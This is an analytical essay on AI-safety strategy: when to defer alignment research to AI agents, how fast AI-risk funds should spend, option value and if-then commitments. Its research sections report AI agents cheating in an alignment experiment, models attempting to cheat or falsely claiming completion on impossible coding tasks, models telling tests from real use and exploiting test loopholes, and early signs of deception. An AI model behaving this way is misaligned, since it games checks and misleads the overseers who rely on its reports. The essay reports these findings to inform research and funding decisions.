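These cases suggest a narrower version of Ord's guess. Early work that named a problem any powerful learning system would have seems to have stayed useful. Work that relied on a particular way of building AI has kept less of its value, although one failed programme is weak evidence. A few efforts that people still remember also can't show whether a typical early project kept a tenth of its value.

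Early field-building looks better, at least in the accounts of people who did it. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years ago and not knowing what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field he was trying to found. Ord writes that it now has hundreds of practitioners and many governments want their help. If the field had grown from five people to 300 in those ten years, it would have grown by about 50% a year. Ord also co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have joined it since 2009.

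Dafoe's example is subject to survivorship bias, because people rarely write essays about fields that never formed. Governments would also have wanted AI advisers after ChatGPT regardless of what Dafoe did. But they could find advisers with several years' experience only because somebody had started early.

### Leaving research to AI systems

Ord's warning that others might do the work later anyway was about human researchers. AI systems may now do that work instead, and much more cheaply. *Which questions can't we punt*, a 2026 essay from Forethought, applies this idea to AI strategy, the study of what people should do about advanced AI, and argues that researchers should postpone any question that better-equipped successors could answer in time.

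The essay defines an early period that ends a month or two after humanity's capacity for strategic research reaches 100 times today's. Its guess is that this point is about five years away, perhaps anywhere from 1.5 to 15. Work done now on questions that matter only after that point could be worth orders of magnitude less than work on questions that matter before it. The essay therefore suggests postponing most research on aligning superintelligence, on who governs space and on the details of AI welfare, apart from a brief first look at each, and putting more effort into questions such as which checks on political power will stop working as AI spreads.

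People's estimates of their own productivity are a poor guide to how soon AI help will come. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, who reported that AI tools made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. In informal polls at Anthropic, users of the strongest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reported that this was double the figure from a few months earlier. Infobae reported that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. The company's measured progress had only about doubled.

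Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) offers more direct evidence from a safety research experiment. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's guidance, as a stand-in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. A score of 0 meant that the strong model ended up no better than its teacher, and 1 meant that it did as well as it possibly could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The AI agents reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 combined hours of work, for about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

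The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which they had used to develop it. But it made no statistically significant difference when Anthropic tried it on a production model. The agents also cheated, though the researchers caught and disqualified these attempts. One agent found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the strong model pick that answer.

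By August, Anthropic had set agents to work on ten alignment failures, including deception and flattery. The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between a model's starting score and a perfect one. On deception they averaged 85%, compared with 20% for six experienced safety researchers. The comparison is unfair to the researchers, who had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

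A second test was closer to real use. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours working on an unfinished version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version, which had been through Anthropic's usual safety training. In April the agents' method had failed on a production model, but four months later, on a different task, agents came close to Anthropic's own result.

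*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the full paper, limits these findings to failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and warns that they may not extend to open-ended research. The agents also relied on earlier human work. For flattery, 98% of their proposals used one published technique. If people had left flattery for AI to solve, the agents would have had less to build on.

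### What has to exist beforehand

AI agents do best when a computer can score the answer. Bowkis and colleagues argue that much alignment research can't be scored this way, because its end product is an estimate of the chance that the next AI system is not "scheming", or secretly pursuing its own goals. Nobody can safely measure this by releasing a powerful system and watching. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much weight to give each result when combining them. People are unreliable at this kind of judgement, and an AI trained to win their approval will tend to make mistakes they don't notice.

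In one of their examples, ten AI-written papers each offer evidence that a new system is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. Suppose the chance of scheming was 30% before the papers, and the theory has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the theory is right, the papers detect any scheming. If it is wrong, they look reassuring whether or not the system is scheming. Ten reassuring papers then leave a chance of scheming of about 8%, and a hundred more based on the same theory would not lower it. A reader who treated the papers as independent would put the chance close to zero.

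In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but here the error might become apparent only after a company had released a dangerous system. Models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues note that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. Reviewers can still catch many such errors fairly easily. The argument that they will become harder to catch rests mostly on reasoning, and there is little data comparing AI and human error rates.

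Two approaches might solve the problem, but neither is ready. Researchers could learn to predict when an AI trained on checkable tasks will also do well on uncheckable ones. Or they could split a large judgement into parts that people can check, and find a sound way to recombine the parts when their errors are related. Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that could start now. In one, a team has an AI agent hide mistakes in a collection of papers, and another team tries to find them with AI help.

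Even if AI helps to invent the checking methods, as supporters of delay can argue, people will still need a check they already trust. Anthropic chose its April problem partly because better ways of learning from a weak supervisor might help to train agents for work that is harder to score, but someone would have to judge whether that training had succeeded. Anthropic expects the bottleneck to move from proposing ideas to evaluating them.

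People to direct the work are also scarce. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the April experiment, that they have far more exciting directions than researchers to pursue them. Cheap AI labour can take over the well-specified projects, but it also increases the need for people who can choose good questions and recognise bad answers.

How much work to postpone also depends on how likely the later help is. A commenter on *Which questions can't we punt* considered a question on which AI might do a hundred times as much work before anyone needs the answer. If the chance of that is 50%, working on the question now loses about half its value, and if the chance is 90%, it loses about nine-tenths. If returns are logarithmic, the field should do half as much total work on the question in the 50% case, and a tenth as much in the 90% case,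 as on an equally important question that AI will not reach in time.

Someone defending the essay replied that the chance could well exceed 90% for some questions. The commenter doubted that this would happen often, because the best tools may stay inside a few companies, or AI may become good at engineering well before it is good at philosophy. Another reader compared research to hiring, which is easier for work you already know how to do. A third pointed out that some preparations, such as monitoring and defences against biological threats, involve physical delays that more thinking cannot remove. Given the 2026 evidence, 90% looks about right for fixing failures that a benchmark already measures, but much too high for judging whether a superhuman system is safe.

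### One researcher's choice

A researcher with a master's degree in machine learning and two years' experience could start a doctorate next autumn, join a safety group in January, or spend 2027 running a training programme for newcomers.

| Question | Doctorate | Direct work now | Training others |
|---|---|---|---|
| How specific is it? | General skills, but the thesis may date | Depends on the project | General |
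| Does it compound? | Yes, mostly after 2032 | A little, through tools and colleagues | Yes, once trainees start work |
| How long are the steps? | About five years | Months per project | About a year before trainees contribute |
| Will others do it later? | AI may do routine thesis research | Very likely for measurable fixes, less so for checking methods | Partly, since others also recruit |

The doctorate loses the most value if AI comes early. With equal weight on Ord's forecast and the November one, a five-year project has to do about one and a half times as much good as a one-year project, and her doctorate would not begin until autumn. Its main benefit, a career as an independent researcher, would come after 2032. It could still be the best choice if AI develops slowly, and it looks better if her supervisor lets her work on checking methods from the first year.

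The value of training others depends on how many researchers she adds to the field. Suppose her programme produces two who would not otherwise have entered it, and that from January 2028 each does as much work as she would. If AI arrives at the end of 2027, the programme will have produced no research. By the end of 2028 it will have produced two years of work, compared with the one she gave up, and by the end of 2031 it will have produced eight. If most of her trainees would have entered the field anyway and she adds only half a researcher, the programme does not make up for her lost year until the end of 2029.

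The value of direct work depends on the project. If she spends 2027 improving a fix for flattery, she will be competing with AI agents. An experiment on finding hidden errors in AI-written research is a better use of the year. People will need the results whichever company leads, and they will need them before they can rely on AI to do the rest. She should also start early because the experiment may take several rounds. She could bring in one or two junior colleagues and get some of the benefit of training without running a programme.

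For someone with her experience, that is probably her best option. An unusually good teacher might do better to run the programme, and someone who cannot yet design an experiment needs training first. If no group will hire her to work on checking methods, the doctorate becomes more attractive, since the alternative may be work that AI agents already do for $22 an hour.

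## Setting the rate at which a fund spends

In the earlier calculation, the donor had to spend her 10 million dollars either all now or all in 2030, but a donor can also spread her money over as many years as she likes. Money she keeps earns a return, while money she spends now helps if AI comes soon. In practice, most funds spend a fraction each year, because good proposals are limited and the tenth million usually goes to weaker ones than the first. Several people have tried to calculate the best fraction, and their answers range from nothing for decades to more than a third of the fund every year.

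### Patient philanthropy

The case for spending slowly starts from the observation that most funders are impatient. If they are already paying for this year's projects, someone who cares as much about people in 2100 as about people today can invest, let the money grow, and pay for what the others leave undone. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, puts this in mathematical form. For a single spender, the best share of the fund to spend each year is

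share = (δ + r(γ − 1)) ÷ γ

Here r is the yearly return on investments, δ is the discount rate, and γ measures how quickly extra spending within a year loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of a year's spending adds the same benefit, and the best share of the fund to spend each year is δ. The return doesn't affect this share, because a fund that has grown gets less from each dollar it spends. A funder with a discount rate of 0.5% should then spend 0.5% of the fund a year. When γ is below 1 and the discount rate is low enough, no share is best, because spending more slowly always does better.

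The result is more extreme when two funders differ in patience. The impatient one pays for everything until her money runs out, and the patient one spends nothing until then. If they start with equal funds, γ is 1, and their discount rates are 5% and 0.5%, then under Trammell's formulas the patient funder waits about 32 years. Real donors do differ this much. Trammell cites a survey of 377 people in the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, in which 44% reported no preference for earlier benefits and 10% reported a discount rate of 5% a year or more.

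A high near-term risk shortens the patient funder's wait, because a yearly chance that the money becomes useless adds to everyone's discount rate. If both funders face a 10% chance each year, their rates rise to 15% and 10.5%. The two rates are now much closer in proportion, so the patient funder starts spending after about 5 years instead of 32. There is still a nearly 40% chance that the money becomes useless before she spends any of it, which she accepts only because the other funder is covering the early years.

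The model also assumes that each year's spending does good in that year, as a food bank's does, but preparation for AI mostly builds up towards one event. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, which argues for saving, concedes that no simple model or empirical finding shows how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time. Anyone setting a spending rate for AI work therefore has to guess how that cost will change.

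### A model with low spending rates

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, Michael Dickens, a donor who writes about when to give, models a fund that decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research. AI arrives at an unknown date. If the fund has paid for enough research by then, humanity survives and the fund can spend its remaining money on other good things; otherwise, everyone dies. Nobody knows in advance how much research is enough.

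If AI has a 50% chance of arriving by about 2050, the best spending rate peaks at 3% of the fund a year. If the median arrival date is 100 years away, the fund should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. Even if the median is only ten years away, the best rate is 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% after that if AI still hasn't arrived.

So the best rate never rises much above 5%, which seems low for a fund that thinks extinction is possible within ten years. The main reason is that the model assigns value to leftover money. In an earlier draft, Dickens gave it no value and only minimised the chance of extinction. The best rates were much higher, and under some assumptions the fund spent everything at a certain point. A donor who doubts that her 10 million will matter after transformative AI arrives should therefore not rely on the 5% figure. The model also assumes that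 money can be turned into research instantly and at any scale, which makes waiting look safer than it is.

### Cook and Corlouer's equations

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) gives leftover money no value and adds much more detail. It models one funder who controls all the money the AI risk community has set aside and wants to maximise the chance that the arrival of artificial general intelligence goes well. The funder can spend on research and influence. *Research* includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. *Influence* is the community's control over how AI develops, through personal connections or laws.

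Three equations describe how the stocks of money (M), research (R) and influence (I) change. With the main inputs filled in, they are

dM/dt = r·M − x_R − x_I

dR/dt = x_R^0.3 − 0.03·R

dI/dt = c·x_I^0.2·I^0.3 − 0.25·I

In the money equation, the fund grows at rate r and shrinks by what it spends on research (x_R) and influence (x_I). The growth rate starts at 20% a year, because new donors were joining quickly, and falls towards 8.5%.

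In the research equation, the exponent of 0.3 means that doubling a year's spending produces only 23% more research. Research loses 3% of its value a year as methods change. In the full equation, existing research can also make new research cheaper or more expensive, but by default the two effects cancel.

Influence has steeper diminishing returns, since doubling the spending buys only 15% more. It also fades much faster, at 25% a year, which halves it in about 2.8 years. One reason is that a company that listens to safety advocates may fall behind one that doesn't. The factor c is how much influence a dollar buys compared with 2015, and it falls as other people compete to influence the same developers. The term I^0.3 raises the funder's return as its influence grows, because people who already have influence find it easier to get more.

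Research and influence combine into a single number for *preparedness*:

S = (w·R^0.3 + (1 − w)·I^0.3)^(1/0.3)

The weight w sets how much research matters compared with influence. With an exponent of 0.3, either can partly replace the other, but a funder with plenty of one and almost none of the other is poorly prepared. The chance of success if AI arrives at time t is then

Q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

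This is an S-shaped curve. When preparedness is far below S₀, a little more of it hardly helps. Near S₀ the chance climbs quickly, and beyond that it levels off. The number l sets how steep the climb is. (The technical appendix leaves out the "1 ÷", which would give chances above 100%, but the simplified version of the model has the right form.)

The funder chooses a spending schedule to maximise

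U = ∫ p(t)·Q(t)·e^(−0.02t) dt

where p(t) is the probability that AI arrives at time t. The last factor is a 2% discount rate, mainly for other catastrophes that would make the work useless.

On the best schedule, the last dollar spent on research in any year adds as much to U as the last dollar spent on influence, and as much as a dollar saved. If saving would do more good, the fund should spend more slowly. No formula gives the best schedule directly, so Cook and Corlouer searched for it by computer, and they warn that the search sometimes misses it.

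### Rates by timeline and difficulty

They ran the model for three timelines and three levels of difficulty. In the easy case, AI arriving in 2022 would have had a 25% chance of going well. The chance was 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case, with a flatter curve each time. The table gives the best average annual spending from 2022 to 2030 as a share of the fund, followed by the improvement in U over a fund that spends a constant 4% a year.

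| Median arrival | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25%, gain 38% | 30%, gain 39% | 35%, gain 12% |
| 2040 | 18%, gain 18% | 12%, gain 15% | 8%, gain 6% |
| 2050 | 15%, gain 12% | 10%, gain 12% | 5–6.5%, gain 2% |

Research and influence each get about half of the money, though spending on influence drops faster after 2030 as influence becomes more expensive. The best schedule is usually 5–15% better than spending exactly the fund's growth each year, which keeps the fund the same size.

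These gains are relative, so if constant spending gives a 20% chance of success, a 15% gain raises it to 23%. The choice of rate matters most when AI is close. In the hard case with a 2050 median, even a badly chosen rate barely reduces the chance of success.

A harder problem calls for faster spending if AI is likely around 2030, because the fund has no time to grow, but for saving if AI is likely in 2040 or later. A small fund on the flat left end of the S-curve gains little by spending, so it does better to wait until it is rich enough to reach the steep part. Richer funds spend faster for the same reason. With ten times the money, a fund spends at a much higher rate and its chance of success roughly doubles, from 0.32 to 0.67.

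Cook and Corlouer concluded that the community was spending too slowly, at no more than 3% a year. That figure is uncertain because it depends on how much of Open Philanthropy's $17.8 billion was meant for AI. Open Philanthropy spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021, and Cook and Corlouer assumed that at least a sixth of its money was meant for AI, which gave a rate of about 2.6%. If the share was a twelfth, the rate would have been over 5%, still below most of the rates in the table.

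### When to buy influence

On their own, the model's inputs for influence favor buying late, which seems at first to contradict its advice to spend quickly. A dollar bought one unit of influence in 2015 and 0.6 units in 2022, which is a reason to buy early. But influence also decays at 25% a year, so a unit bought in 2015 shrinks to e^(−0.25 × 7), or about 0.17, by 2022. A dollar spent in 2022 therefore leaves the funder with about 3.5 times as much influence that year as a dollar spent in 2015. She could also have invested the 2015 dollar at 20% a year and had about 3.6 dollars to spend by 2022.

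Diminishing returns can reverse this. An advocacy group whose budget suddenly becomes much larger, for example, still has the same number of legislators to meet and the same number of days to meet them in. Suppose a funder receives 1 million dollars at the start of each year from 2015 to 2022, and measure influence in units of what the first million buys. If she spends each million as it arrives, and the price rises smoothly between the years given, she has about 2.9 units in 2022 after allowing for decay. If she invests everything at 20% until 2022, she has 16.5 million dollars, but spending it all in one year buys only 16.5^0.2 × 0.6, or about 1.05 units. Waiting gives her twice as much money to spend but little more than a third of the influence.

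Existing influence also makes it easier to gain more. With the exponent of 0.3, a group with four times another's influence gains about 1.5 times as much new influence from the same spending. The 2.9 units above leave out this effect, so the steady spender's true advantage is larger. Taken literally, the equation means that a funder with no influence could never gain any, which is too strong, but newcomers to a legislature do tend to have a slow first year.

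Finally, AI may arrive before a fund that waits has spent its money. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, decay is no longer a reason to wait, because influence bought next year will on average decay for as long before AI arrives as influence bought this year. Waiting to spend one more dollar is then better only if its investment return exceeds the chance of arrival plus the rise in the price of influence. From 2015 to 2022, the influence a dollar bought fell by about 7% a year. On Ord's forecast of a 1 in 5 chance over five years, or a little over 4% a year, the investment would have to earn more than about 12% a year. On the AI Futures Project's November forecast of a 50% chance before 2028, the money would have to more than double in a year.

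Few people can now be sure that AI will not arrive before 2040, but a funder who was sure should still do most of her spending in the late 2030s.

### A late warning

Some funders hope to save their money until they know that AI is about to arrive. Cook and Corlouer call this warning a fire alarm and guess that it would last about six months, roughly the time a careful company might keep its lead over a less careful one. They expect each dollar to achieve less in that period, because people would be panicking and the most useful technical work might happen inside secure buildings where outside money would help little.

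Even so, in these results U is 36% higher than with no warning if funders can spend 10% of their money over six months of warning, and 56% higher if they can spend 20% over a full year. The best spending rate before the warning also goes up, although a warning might seem to justify saving more. A likely reason is that existing research and influence make late spending more effective, so a fund that has already built trusted organisations gets more out of the last six months.

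These percentages are unreliable because of an error that Trammell found. The model is meant to make late money less effective by giving it a smaller exponent, which for influence is 0.1 instead of 0.2. This works for 100 million dollars measured in millions, since 100^0.2 is 2.5 and 100^0.1 is 1.6. But measured in billions, the same sum is 0.1, and late money becomes more effective, since 0.1^0.2 is 0.63 and 0.1^0.1 is 0.79. Cook has acknowledged the problem and says he has not recomputed the results. The error doesn't affect the rates in the table, because they assume no warning.

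### How far to trust the rates

The model has about 40 inputs. Cook guessed their values and says he thought about each for at least five minutes, sometimes no longer. His 90% range for the starting money is $1 billion to $15 billion. His 90% range for the exponent on existing influence is −0.75 to 1, so he was unsure even whether having influence makes it cheaper or more expensive to gain more.

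In a later addition, he drew nearly all the inputs at random from such ranges and looked for rates that did well across the results. The best constant rate was 4–6% a year. When the rate could change once, in 2030, the best choice was about 8% before and 6% after. He used few samples, and this run included the faulty treatment of late warnings. But the rates are well below most of those in the table, and the 4–6% is close to the highest rates Dickens found. The 35% from the hard case with a 2030 median is the extreme of the range, so it is misleading on its own.

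Cook and Corlouer also tried a second model, in which the community has a stock of skills, people and trust that grows by itself, at 40% a year at first, slowing to 20%. The community can "crunch" some of this stock into urgent work that soon loses its value. It should use up 5–10% of the stock a year with a 2030 median, and at most about 3% with a median of 2040 or 2050.

The main model omits research that other people pay for. The paper considers this the model's biggest weakness, especially for anyone who expects AI to take a long time. It argues that the omission does no harm if there is little outside research, and that the fund's own schedule hardly matters if there is a lot. This argument leaves out the cases in between, where a grant now might lead universities or governments to take up the work.

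The model also assumes that spending doesn't affect when AI arrives. A campaign that delayed AI by two years would get no credit for the delay, so the model probably undervalues influence. It holds the rate of diminishing returns fixed over time, although grants in 2022 may have made it easier to spend money well in 2026.

The biggest problem for an individual donor is that the best rate applies to the whole community's money. Suppose the community has 4 billion dollars and spends 3% of it a year, or 120 million, when it should spend 12%, or 480 million. A donor with 10 million who spends 12% of it closes only 1.2 million of the 360 million gap. If she believes the model, she should give all 10 million at once, since most of the gap would still remain. If the community were spending too fast, she should give nothing for now. Trammell describes the same division of labour between patient and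 impatient funders.

### What has changed since 2022

The earliest of the three timelines had a 25% chance of arrival by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2030. Ord's median is still later than 2030, but the November forecasts are earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review published in April, found that several independent methods gave earlier dates than before and that the gap between optimists and pessimists had narrowed. Earlier dates raise the spending rate. In the medium case, moving the median from 2040 to 2030 raises it from 12% to 30%.

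The estimate of available money was wrong within weeks. More than half of the 32.3 billion dollars counted in the wider community belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. This loss lowered the best spending rate at the time, because a poorer fund should save more. But after Anthropic's share sale in November 2026, its seven co-founders' promise to give away 80% of their holdings was worth about 112 billion dollars, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. If a tenth of that went to AI risk, it would be nearly three times the 4 billion dollars in the model. A community that expects to be this much richer should spend its present money faster.

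Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports an argument from Jeff Kaufman, who works on biological security, that smaller donors should also give before the new money arrives. If a charity will receive a lot of money next year, a dollar is worth more to it now than it will be then. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so a donor who accepts the argument has a few months to act on it.

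Cheaper research, by contrast, favors waiting. The model treats AI progress and safety research as independent, but AI agents now do some safety research for $22 an hour. If prices keep falling, a research dollar will buy more in 2028 than in 2027. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines a related choice, when to pause AI development and put the computing power into safety research. A later pause does better only if stronger models make the research more productive and earlier knowledge would have lost its value by the time people needed it. Cook guessed that research loses only 3% of its value a year, and at that rate the case for waiting depends almost entirely on higher productivity. Higher productivity may justify waiting to work on problems a computer can score, but much less so for methods of checking AI-written research.

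The price of influence has probably risen faster than the 2022 guesses allowed, now that AI companies and their opponents are spending heavily on politics. This favours buying influence earlier. Of these changes, only cheaper research clearly lowers the best spending rate today, and it applies to only part of a fund.

### The 2026 argument over saving

Most of the recent formal work doesn't give donors a spending rate. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) is about how a developer should time and fund its own safety research. The related models it lists mostly concern when to slow or stop AI progress, how much to spend on safety, or why competing developers neglect it.

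Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, uses a much simpler method than his first model. He had put a large sum from a technology start-up into a charitable fund and wanted to know how much to give each year. If he knew that AI would make his money useless in exactly five years, he would give 20% of it each year, since he can't tell whether early gifts or better-informed late ones do more good. If he knew it would take ten years, he would give 10%. If he thinks the two equally likely, he applies each plan to half of the money, so he would give 15% of the original fund in each of the first five years and 5% in each of the next five. For a full probability distribution, the first year's share is the sum of p(n)/n over all n, where p(n) is the probability that AI arrives in year n. With a median of seven years, he would give about 20% in the first year and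 less each year after that.

On this basis, the donor should give about 13% of her 10 million dollars in 2027 if she spreads Ord's probabilities evenly between the dates he gives. If she instead assumes a 50% chance of arrival in 2027 and a 25% chance in each later year, she should give about 64%. If she weights the two forecasts equally, she should give 38%, or about 3.8 million dollars.

Dickens left out investment returns, and a reader objected that funds betting on AI might earn 50–100% a year. Dickens replied that such funds' past returns are public, so the price of AI shares should already reflect them, and that he normally assumes a 5% return after inflation.

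In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a conversation from July 2026, Forethought philosopher Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that returns could be much larger. They say a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously could plausibly expect to multiply her money by 10 to 100. They think most philanthropic money should be given after AI becomes as capable as people, during the period of very rapid progress that might follow, when funders could buy AI labour instead of competing for scarce staff.

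They also list reasons for doubt. New money might crowd out the old, donors might lose their good intentions while they wait, and giving well on a large scale might require years of practical experience that AI labour can't replace. They think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, who can usually find good uses for their money without waiting for AI labour.

In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) writes that a draft by MacAskill suggested a large donor might give away about 5% of her philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N, writing for the grantmaking platform Manifund, argues for 30–50%. Ignoring growth, this means spending 10–18% of the remaining fund each year, compared with about 1.5% under MacAskill's suggestion.

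Her main argument is that other donors hold AI shares too. A donor might be able to supply half of this year's funding by giving 1 billion dollars now. If the donor waits and the money grows tenfold, so will everyone else's, and the donor's 10 billion will be about 1% of a trillion-dollar yearly total. The argument works only if impact depends on a donor's share of the total and the others give at that rate. She assumes that 100 billion dollars a year is waiting to become available, whereas KSL quotes an estimate of at least 37 billion a year from the wealth of the leading American AI firms, for all causes together. Even at the lower figure, the donor's share falls from a half to under 3%.

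Carol N also points out that organisations need time to work out what to do and to earn trust, and that donors learn to give by giving. A large donor who gives away 5% of her fortune by the end of 2029 may then have to spend most of it with little practice.

Mowshowitz objected more strongly that by the time MacAskill wants to spend, people will either have lost already or have plenty of funding. Carol N traces this disagreement to a difference in aims. MacAskill thinks that futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in value, so he cares most about steering towards the best ones, and money for that might do more good during or after the transition. For a donor who mainly wants to prevent a takeover, high returns are worth much less, because they come in scenarios where it may soon be too late to spend them.

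Cook has also moved towards faster spending, because he guesses that capital most likely won't be useful once AI automates science.

The donor in this report's example has a small fund, mainly wants to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, and has no special skill at investing. She should probably give about $4 million in 2027, most of it before the spring. If she trusts the view that the community as a whole is spending too slowly, she should give all $10 million. A 5% return roughly covers the yearly risk on Ord's forecast but falls far short of it on the November forecast, so keeping the other $6 million would make sense only if she expects to learn how to spend it better.

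## Deciding when to wait for better information

A donor who gives $4 million in 2027 and keeps $6 million is betting that she will learn something useful before she spends the rest. She gives up part of the chance to help by waiting, so the information has to be worth more than that loss. Economists worked out how to value this kind of choice in the 1970s while studying whether to build on wild land.

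### Choices that nobody can undo

Suppose a planner can flood a valley to build a dam worth 100. If left alone, the valley will be worth either 160 or 20, with equal chances, so its average value is 90. If she compares averages, she builds the dam. But if she waits a year and learns the valley's value, she can keep it if it is worth 160 and build the dam if it is worth 20. That gives her 130 on average, minus whatever the dam would have earned that year. The extra 30 is option value, which exists because she can still build the dam next year but can't undo the flooding once she has built it.

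Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the argument in 1974. In the same year, Claude Henry showed that a planner who replaces uncertain values with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often. The argument holds only if the planner learns something by waiting and one of her choices rules out the others.

Grants and researchers' time both meet the second condition, and when the danger is far off, nearsightedness makes it easy to spend them on the wrong problem. The case for waiting therefore applies even to someone who is sure that AI is dangerous, because they may still be too unsure of the solution to fund one yet.

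Arrow and Fisher's valley stayed as it was while the planner made up her mind, but AI companies keep building while the donor waits, and some of what they do is permanent. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can recall an open-weight model, one whose developer has let anyone download it. A company that releases such a model is in the position of the planner who floods the valley. The same reasoning therefore supports a donor who holds on to her money and a regulator who makes a company delay a release, because a regulator can keep options open by acting early.

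### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that regulators can easily change a technology while it is young, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the economy depends on it and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission in the early days of the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

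Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve this. He advised people to assume that they would make mistakes and to choose measures they could correct. If a good measure fails, the failure is quick and inexpensive to detect, does little damage in the meantime and is inexpensive to fix. This favours a reporting rule with a review date over a detailed technical standard written into law in AI policy, and a two-year grant over an endowment for a donor. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, similarly advised companies to put risk measures into use early and improve them, as they do with products.

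Measures that can be corrected later work best when harm starts small. A company can fix a failed fraud filter after victims complain, but if a safeguard against an AI takeover fails, there may be nobody in a position to fix it. Correctable measures are still worth having against a takeover, but people have to find the faults beforehand, through tests and minor incidents.

### When waiting pays

A small example shows how much delay a funder should accept. She must choose between plan A and plan B, only one of which will address the real problem. Backing the right plan from the start is worth 100, and backing the wrong one is worth nothing. She thinks A is right with probability 0.6, so backing A now has an expected value of 60.

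If she waits, she finds out which plan is right. But she starts late and keeps only a share k of the value, and there is a probability h that she loses the chance altogether, perhaps because AI arrives or a legislature closes the subject. Waiting is worth 100 × (1 − h) × k, so it beats acting now when

(1 − h) × k > 0.6

With h at 0.2 and k at 0.9, waiting is worth 72 and the funder should wait. With h at 0.3 and k at 0.8, waiting is worth 56 and she should act. These cases are close enough that a funder who isn't sure whether her risk of losing the chance is 20% or 30% can't be sure whether to wait.

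She can also spend a little now on both plans. Suppose she loses 10 points by doing this, because some of the money goes to the wrong plan, but halves both the risk of missing the chance and the share of value lost to delay.

| Choice | h = 0.2, k = 0.9 | h = 0.3, k = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Act now on plan A | 60 | 60 |
| Wait | 72 | 56 |
| Start both plans on a small scale | 75.5 | 66.5 |

The small start does best in both cases only because it is assumed to change h and k. If it left them unchanged, it would be worth 62 in the first case, where waiting would have been better, and 46 in the second, where backing plan A would have been better. So before paying for a pilot project, she should ask which options it will keep open. Hiring two people who could later lead either plan would probably keep both plans open, but two literature reviews probably wouldn't.

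Collingridge's remedy also changes the calculation. If she can still recover 40 points by switching to B after finding that A is wrong, acting now is worth 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 76 points, which is more than waiting is worth in either case.

The example also overstates the value of waiting, because it assumes that the funder will learn the answer for certain. Suppose she has only an 80% chance of picking the right plan after the delay. In the first case, the value of waiting falls from 72 to 57.6, and she should act now. Waiting makes sense only if her chance of choosing correctly later is at least 83%. How much people learn about AI risk by waiting therefore matters as much as how much time they lose.

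### The evidence dilemma

Governments face the same choice, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their effects emerges slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to AI's risks. Their report, which had more than 100 expert contributors, including nominees from over 30 countries, doesn't recommend a particular policy.

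Some findings suggest that people will learn less by waiting than they hope. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Test results also don't reliably predict how a system will perform in practice. And developers have commercial reasons to keep important information to themselves, which an outside funder can do little about.

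A policymaker who waited from 2024 to 2026 knew much more at the end, but she also had less time and stronger systems to deal with. When the report came out in February, Bengio told Transformer, in *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), that a number of concerns had been only theoretical until the past year, and that some leading models had since shown early signs of deception and cheating. He added that AI was advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025), which he wrote with the lead writers, had already explained why they were publishing an update between editions.

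### If-then commitments

One way to avoid choosing between action and delay is to decide now what to do if a particular thing happens. Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes commitments of the form "if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place". If the mitigations aren't ready, the developer delays releasing the model, or even developing it further, until they are.

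In his main example, the tripwire is a model's ability to advise someone with bad intentions well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. A company whose model can do this must make sure that even a determined user can't get such advice from it, and must store the model so securely that terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. Nobody can test for this ability directly, so developers use easier substitutes, such as questions about biology. They also leave a buffer by acting when a model seems close to the tripwire.

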